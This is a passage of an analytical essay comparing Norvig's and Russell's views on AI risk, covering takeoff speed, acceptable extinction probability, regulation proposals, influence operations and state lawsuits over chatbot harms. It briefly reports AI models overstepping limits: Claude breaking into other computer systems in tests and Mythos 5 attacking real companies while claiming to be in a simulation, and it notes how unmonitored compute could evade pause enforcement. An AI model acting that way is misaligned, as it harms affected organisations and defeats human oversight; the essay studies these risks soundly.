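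Norvig's claim that nothing close to such an agent existed no longer holds. By the following summer, Mythos 5 could act as a crude version of one. OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the longer research tasks they were given, and research often means trying something to see what happens. Norvig's claim was odd even when he made it, because two years earlier he had said that an AI that could run an online business was probably imminent.

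His practical conclusion may still be sound. An agent can take three tries to get past a registration form, but one that learned an airline's rules by breaking them would lose money and annoy the airline, and some rules might come up only once a year. The agents' 75 percent failure rate on code for running models may have a similar cause, since that code has to work with complicated existing systems. For quite a while, companies could still need people who know the exceptions, even if some agents can already discover some of them.

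### Time for a remedy

Russell has said that safeguards might take a decade. If they do, his fourth premise is true unless superintelligence takes longer than that or people delay it. In 2016, he expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away, which seemed to leave plenty of time. The evidence since then makes the premise more plausible, but it doesn't establish when superintelligence will arrive.

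If AI speeds up all research equally, safety can still fall behind, because a remedy must also be put into practice. Suppose superintelligence is ten years of research away, and a remedy needs six years of research, then four years for governments to write rules, inspectors to learn to apply them and companies to rebuild their systems. Both would be ready at the same time. If AI doubles the speed of all research, superintelligence arrives in five years. The remedy takes seven years, three for research and four to put it into practice, so it arrives two years late.

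How fast AI improves therefore matters separately from when advanced AI arrives, and Norvig's doubts about a hard takeoff are only partly reassuring. He favors laws, licenses and outside testers, which are the safeguards that AI speeds up least. They would work best if progress were as gradual as he expects.

People could also make the fourth premise false on purpose. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits could be based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, because he thinks companies must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. He also warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't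 measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI partly credits for the recent acceleration.

Governments would also find such a delay difficult to enforce. Many proposed international agreements rely on monitoring the largest computer clusters, on the assumption that nobody can train a dangerous model without one. After Kaplan's article appeared, a forum user pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that if leading models need less computing power than people thought, unmonitored computers may soon be enough to train a dangerous one. A reply noted that Kaplan had written only of "most" Claude models, so the strongest may still need more. But better algorithms keep lowering the requirement, and a pause that inspectors could enforce today may be much harder to enforce after a decade of safety work.

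## Which risks to work on first

Two people could agree on how likely extinction from AI is and still choose to work on different problems, because they disagree about what research can achieve. Suppose both put the chance at 1 percent. One thinks a billion dollars of research would cut it by a tenth, to 0.9 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average. The other thinks the research would achieve nothing, because nobody knows yet what the dangerous machines will look like, and would rather spend the money helping people whom chatbots are harming today.

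They could also weigh the parts of a risk differently. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as hazard (how likely the bad event is) times exposure (how much is in its path) times vulnerability (how badly the event would damage what is exposed). Benthall, who is skeptical about extinction, grants that its exposure is enormous, since it would take every human life from then on, but he thinks more mundane losses are far more likely. Someone who looks mainly at exposure will put extinction ahead of a mundane loss like fraud, and looking mainly at hazard will reverse that order.

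In his best-known argument about priorities, Russell sets a limit on the acceptable chance of extinction instead of making this comparison. He says that AI companies are far from meeting that limit.

### One in 100 million

The argument begins with nuclear reactors, which society allows because the chance of a meltdown is tiny and the electricity is useful. Extinction would be much worse than a meltdown, so the acceptable chance of it must be smaller still.

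Russell's figures vary a little. Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* quotes him in late 2025 as putting the acceptable chance of a meltdown at 1 in 10 million per year, and of extinction at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. Koch's *Germansplaining* reports that at a Munich conference in January 2026 he used 1 in a million for a meltdown and 1 in 100 million for extinction. He also gave 1 in 100 million per year in testimony quoted by PC Gamer, but there he compared it with the background risk from asteroids.

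Asteroids are the better comparison. If a bad meltdown eventually kills 4,000 people, a common estimate for Chernobyl, then extinction would kill 2 million times as many. Dividing Russell's 1 in 10 million by that factor gives a limit of 1 in 20 trillion per year, which asteroids alone would exceed. The reactor figures are also targets that the industry has missed. Five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, a rate of about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

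In Munich, Russell compared his limit with the risk of nearly 1 in 10 that some chief executives acknowledge, and said we are off by a factor of 10 million. The division is correct, because 10 percent is 10 million times 1 in 100 million. But his limit is per year, and the executives' figures usually cover a longer, unstated period. He gave Whitworth a lower figure, saying that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Converting the 10 percent to a yearly risk may explain the difference:

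| Chance of extinction | Period | Chance per year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 10% | 10 million |
| 10% | 10 years | about 1% | about 1 million |
| 10% | 100 years | about 0.1% | about 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 years | 0.001% | 1,000 |

Russell may have had a decade and a century in mind, or he may have been careless with the numbers. Some of the estimates he relies on also cover outcomes other than extinction. Whitworth describes Amodei's 25 percent as the probability of "catastrophic harm to humanity", which people might survive.

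These problems hardly affect his conclusion. Even if the executives exaggerate the risk a thousandfold, as in the last row of the table, it is still 1,000 times the limit. Anyone who rejects the argument has to believe that the chance of extinction is practically zero or that Russell's limit is far too strict.

Russell's limit looks too strict to anyone who weighs AI's benefits against its risks. Suppose AI saved a million lives a year through better medicine. Counting only people alive today, this would offset a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction per year, which is 12,500 times Russell's limit. But a 10 percent chance over a decade works out to about 80 times that annual risk. Even an AI that prevented all of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year would offset an extinction risk of only 0.75 percent per year. The benefits are a good reason to dispute Russell's exact number, but they don't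 justify the risks the executives describe.

In another way, the limit is too lenient. It has to cover all AI systems together, since one failure would be enough to cause extinction. If 50 companies each kept their own risk to 1 in 100 million per year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 2 million per year.

The argument also doesn't show that extinction should get more money or attention than other harms. A city can set a strict limit on arsenic in its water and still spend most of its health budget on heart disease. Russell would apply limits to smaller dangers too. He told NDTV in New Delhi that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", so bad medical advice from a chatbot could have its own, much looser limit.

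### What Russell asks of governments

Russell's demands have grown since the 2023 pause letter. He told the World Economic Forum's podcast that year that people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research. He wanted companies to stop developing and releasing more powerful models until regulation could catch up, because the technology was moving fast and governments move slowly. The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, which was a short time for that, and he admitted he wasn't ready to write down the rules himself.

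He did propose two rules to start with, both dealing with present harms. The first would ban AI systems from impersonating human beings. The second would penalize companies whose systems give the public medical, legal or investment advice, much as unlicensed people are penalized for doing so. He called the first rule a "gateway drug", because a government that passed it would discover it could regulate the industry after all.

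By July 2024, when he gave the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell wanted developers to prove in advance that their systems would not cross certain red lines. He also wanted a violation detector that nobody could remove, with an off switch as a backup. One of the red lines was breaking into other computer systems, which Claude did during tests two years later. A rule that applied only when a company released a model could therefore have come too late.

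Companies object that nobody can make confident promises about how such systems will behave. Russell answered with a parody of the history of aviation, in which the industry gives up on the Wright brothers' machine and breeds larger and larger birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because they keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, so the breeders lobby Congress to abolish the rules. Russell's point is that the AI companies chose their technology, and the public shouldn't have to lower its standards to suit them.

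The parody is a fair reply to the companies' excuse, but it depends on a safer technology being available. Russell has suggested one, an AI system that only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical proof. He thinks it could be very valuable and fairly easy to prove safe. It couldn't hold a conversation or run a business, though, so it would replace only some of what companies sell.

Rules also have to be enforced against people who ignore them. Computers today will run almost any program. Russell wants chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking one is quick, much as it is easier to check a finished sudoku than to solve it. The chip could check the proof without relying on a central authority. He would also stop approved software from running on ordinary chips, to give people a reason to switch. He told Whitworth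 that this is his best bet against unsafe AI, though a challenging one. At present the chips could not run any large language model, because nobody can write a proof that one is safe.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence went further than the 2023 letter, which had asked for a pause of at least six months. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

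Russell told Whitworth that the United States is now "the odd one out" because other countries increasingly recognize that everyone loses if AI becomes uncontrollable. He rejects the argument that American rules would hand the lead to an unregulated China, since China makes developers submit their systems for government testing. According to Bove, the Trump administration has tried to remove most state-level regulation of AI. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, welcoming calls for pacing and coordination but saying the situation required practical solutions.

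### Norvig's list

In the Digital Disruption interview, Norvig said his main worries were misinformation, bad actors with more powerful tools, inequality, jobs that change too fast, and addictive products. He had the first two in mind when he called AI another tool for the bad guys, but the other three can arise without bad actors.

He thinks inequality comes from digital technology in general. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so whoever owns the best one can sell it to everybody, and wealth ends up with a few people. He calls this dangerous for society.

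On jobs, Norvig worries mainly about the speed of change. Most Americans were once farmers, and now only a couple of percent are, but that change took generations. Farmers could be pleased that their children were going to college and taking jobs in the city. Norvig said it is much harder for a person to lose one job after another. He expects plenty of work to remain, but he can imagine an economy that grows while everybody feels worse.

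He compares a full-time job to an insurance policy. Most people could probably do more good by dividing their time among several companies, but their income would be uncertain, so they accept a less efficient arrangement in exchange for steady pay. If AI makes jobs less steady, people will need some other insurance, perhaps guilds or a universal basic income.

Norvig was arguably more worried about jobs than Russell in late 2025. Russell told Whitworth that he wasn't convinced AI was about to make millions of workers redundant, and that the evidence of its usefulness was "pretty mixed", even for routine programming. That judgment looks worse now, because by the following October OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them.

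Norvig discussed addiction when the host brought up *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. Norvig said plenty of people already have a chatbot as a boyfriend or girlfriend. This didn't surprise him, because his daughter completely loved her teddy bear, which was hardly interactive. But he put chatbots among the things that give pleasure in moderation and do harm when people become addicted.

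Norvig's view that existing law could cover most of the issues fits only part of this list. Fraud is already a crime, but getting rich by selling software is legal, and laying people off usually is too. For these problems he wants better social safety nets, though he isn't sure which kind. Only governments can provide them on a large scale, and he thinks governments react more slowly than AI develops. He hopes company policies and professional certification will make up for slow governments elsewhere, but they can't fund unemployment benefits.

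Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI tries to help governments keep up with AI. Norvig said it had recently held a boot camp to teach congressional aides about the state of AI and what Congress might do about it. He described the institute's work as education more than advocacy, while Russell's work with governments includes a good deal of advocacy.

### Fake journalists and state lawsuits

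In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The company's findings are relevant to Norvig's claim that spreading falsehoods is harder than producing them.

The Record described the campaigns in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. They also ran a front research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know what they were part of. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or re-placed nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

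This mostly supports Norvig. The comments were the easiest part to produce and apparently achieved the least, while the fake journalists and the research center helped the other material reach people. But a convincing forgery used to take skill, and ChatGPT may have replaced some of that skill as well as increasing the volume. Also, OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to catch.

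In 2023, Russell gave the World Economic Forum an example in which producing falsehoods matters more. An AI system reads what a person has posted online and writes an article meant to make that person less supportive of Ukraine. He said it could do this for a million people before lunch and, if it worked 10 percent of the time, for 50 million in the afternoon. At that rate, it would change 5 million minds if everyone read their article, but only 50,000 if 1 in 100 did. Personal messages make persuasion easier, but somebody still has to get people to read them. This is less of an obstacle for a chatbot that misleads its own users, because they are already reading. Russell noted in Munich that AI can speak directly to billions of people.

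In the same 2023 interview, the host asked Russell whether he was more concerned about misuse or about AI going rogue. Russell said he wasn't too concerned about GPT-4 going rogue, because language models seemed bad at long-term planning, but he called misuse "certainly very feasible". For the systems of that time, he ranked the two risks much as Norvig did.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to users, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has industry-leading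 protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

The suits suggest that Norvig was right to take this kind of harm seriously, though their claims are still only allegations. They also give some support to his view of the law, because states have long been able to sue a company that calls a dangerous product safe and didn't have to wait for Congress to pass a law about chatbots. But ChatGPT had been available for almost four years by then, so even if existing law covers such cases, it may be enforced too late for the people who have been hurt.

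Russell also uses such cases. In Munich he cited transcripts in which a child was clearly suicidal and a chatbot offered companionship but didn't suggest a therapist. He took them as evidence that developers can't control their systems. Better safeguards for children would address Norvig's concern about users, but Russell would still want to know why the training had failed.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

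Some researchers think warnings like Russell's make present harms worse by drawing attention away from them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction. Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, also wrote with Norvig that AGI had already arrived. But Norvig signed the statement that *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* criticizes, so it would be wrong to assume he shares that essay's view.

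Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI could cause extinction, but think it very unlikely. They expect a superintelligence to see that it needs people, because AI depends on them for electricity, chips and raw materials. It could do without people only if machines ran everything from mines to power plants, and people would have many chances to intervene before then. Governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems, so making extinction a global priority would take resources from work on surveillance, biased decisions, lost jobs and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments.

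They also write that prioritizing extinction risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, but that dealing with known harms doesn't make it harder to prevent extinction. One of their examples is a rule against releasing open models, which might keep a dangerous system out of circulation but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

The conflict is real, but the asymmetry is weaker than they suggest. They acknowledge that some research on existential risk, such as work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics or detecting when they manipulate people, would have immediate benefits. Their confidence that a superintelligence would recognize its dependence on people is also doubtful. Mythos 5 kept saying it was in a simulation while it attacked real companies, and a more capable machine might misjudge its situation in some other way.

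*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes another version of the distraction argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made people more interested in investing in AI, and the investment then made others more worried about extinction. Even if the talk did attract investors, anyone making the argument would still have to show that the extra money kept people from dealing with present harms.

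Hoes and Gilardi found that people exposed to stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't show what happens in a legislature or a funding agency, where an hour or a dollar spent on one problem isn't available for another. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

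Extinction was all over the news in September 2026, and eight states sued over present harms in October. This is slight evidence about institutions. The states had probably been preparing for months, so the timing shows only that the publicity about extinction didn't stop them from suing.

The case for putting present harms first has also lost one of its main supports. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. OpenAI and METR have since published a good deal of such evidence. The advice was explicitly temporary, and the commentary said that safety measures would become necessary as AI approached general intelligence. By its own reasoning, extinction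 should now rank higher than it did in July 2025. However, Brookings was still asking whether existential fears are overshadowing immediate threats in the description of its September 2026 podcast, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

### Ten thousand lives

Richards and colleagues also compare the case for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that one should believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction is infinitely bad too, then even a one in a trillion chance of it outweighs every other problem, which seems absurd. But one can compare extinction with other problems without treating it as infinitely bad, by counting only the 8 billion people alive today.

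Suppose a government can pay for one of two programs. The first will certainly save 10,000 lives, perhaps by making chatbots safer for people in crisis. The second slightly lowers the chance of extinction. On average they save the same number of lives if the second lowers the chance by

10,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000125

or 1.25 in a million. If it lowers the chance by more than that, it saves more lives on average. The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a similar calculation about a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reckons that if they could reduce the risk by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is 800 times as many as the first program saves.

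The result depends heavily on what one assumes:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that equals 10,000 certain lives |
|---|---|
| The program works, and only living people count | 1.25 in a million |
| A life saved for certain counts ten times as much | 12.5 in a million |
| The program has a 1 percent chance of working | 125 in a million |
| Future people count too, for a total of 800 billion | 0.0125 in a million |

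The third row probably matters most in practice. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction the way doctors can count the patients they save. If a program would cut the risk by 0.1 percent but has less than a 1 in 800 chance of working, saving 10,000 lives for certain is the better choice. A program could also backfire, for instance if a pause held back careful companies and let a careless one overtake them. If it is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected value is zero, however many people are at stake.

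Counting future people, however, strongly favors working on extinction risk, because extinction would prevent all of their lives. Some philosophers think this makes extinction incomparably worse than any other disaster. Others think nobody is harmed by never being born. The example doesn't depend on who is right, because a very small cut in the risk is worth a lot even if only living people count.

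Most of the risks on Norvig's list aren't about deaths, so comparing them with extinction requires a common measure, such as years of good life. Suppose AI makes life 10 percent worse for 500 million workers for five years. That is as bad as losing 250 million years of good life. If the 8 billion people alive have 40 years left on average, extinction would mean losing 320 billion years. The job disruption is then as bad as a 0.08 percent chance of extinction, or about 1 in 1,300. If both problems are equally easy to reduce, someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10 percent should worry more about extinction, while someone who thinks it is 1 in 10,000 should worry more about the jobs.

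Norvig has not offered a calculation like the one above to explain his emphasis, so it may not reflect his reasons. Russell relies on a limit that a company can use to decide when to stop, but it doesn't determine how a government should divide its budget.

Some people also have moral reasons to put present harms first, regardless of which harms are greater in total. A company that is hurting its own users has a duty to stop, and it can't excuse itself by donating to research on extinction. This reasoning also applies to Russell's worry, because a company that puts everyone at risk does so without their consent. He complained to Whitworth that those who want to speed up AI have no right to bring about human extinction without asking everyone else.

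### Employers, roles and interviewers

Norvig works at Google as well as Stanford. Russell runs a research center on AI safety, is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and was Elon Musk's only expert witness on AI technology in the OpenAI trial, as eWeek notes. It is hard to tell from the record whether this work shaped their priorities. Google has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI, yet Norvig signed a statement that listed AI alongside nuclear war as a risk. Russell had warned about AI for years before Musk's lawyers paid him.

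Their roles help explain what they talk about. Norvig teaches, mentors startups and advises companies that want to use AI, and most of them need help with problems they will face this year. Russell spends much of his time with governments and journalists who want to know whether the technology should go ahead at all. Each man may also be working where he can do the most good. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician who founded the institute, readily admits that an international treaty would probably do far more for safety than better theory from mathematicians. Tsimerman works on the theory anyway because that is what mathematicians can contribute.

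Gowers changed his priorities without changing employer or making a firm estimate of the risk. Until recently he worried more about climate change than about AI. He had avoided thinking hard about extinction, partly because he feared it would leave him with moral responsibilities he didn't want. He joined the institute's advisory panel because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and thought the stakes were high enough that many people should try to find out.

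When Norvig listed his worries for Digital Disruption, the host had asked about realistic risks "in the next handful of years". Someone who feared superintelligence as much as Russell does, but expected it in 15 years, could have given the same list.
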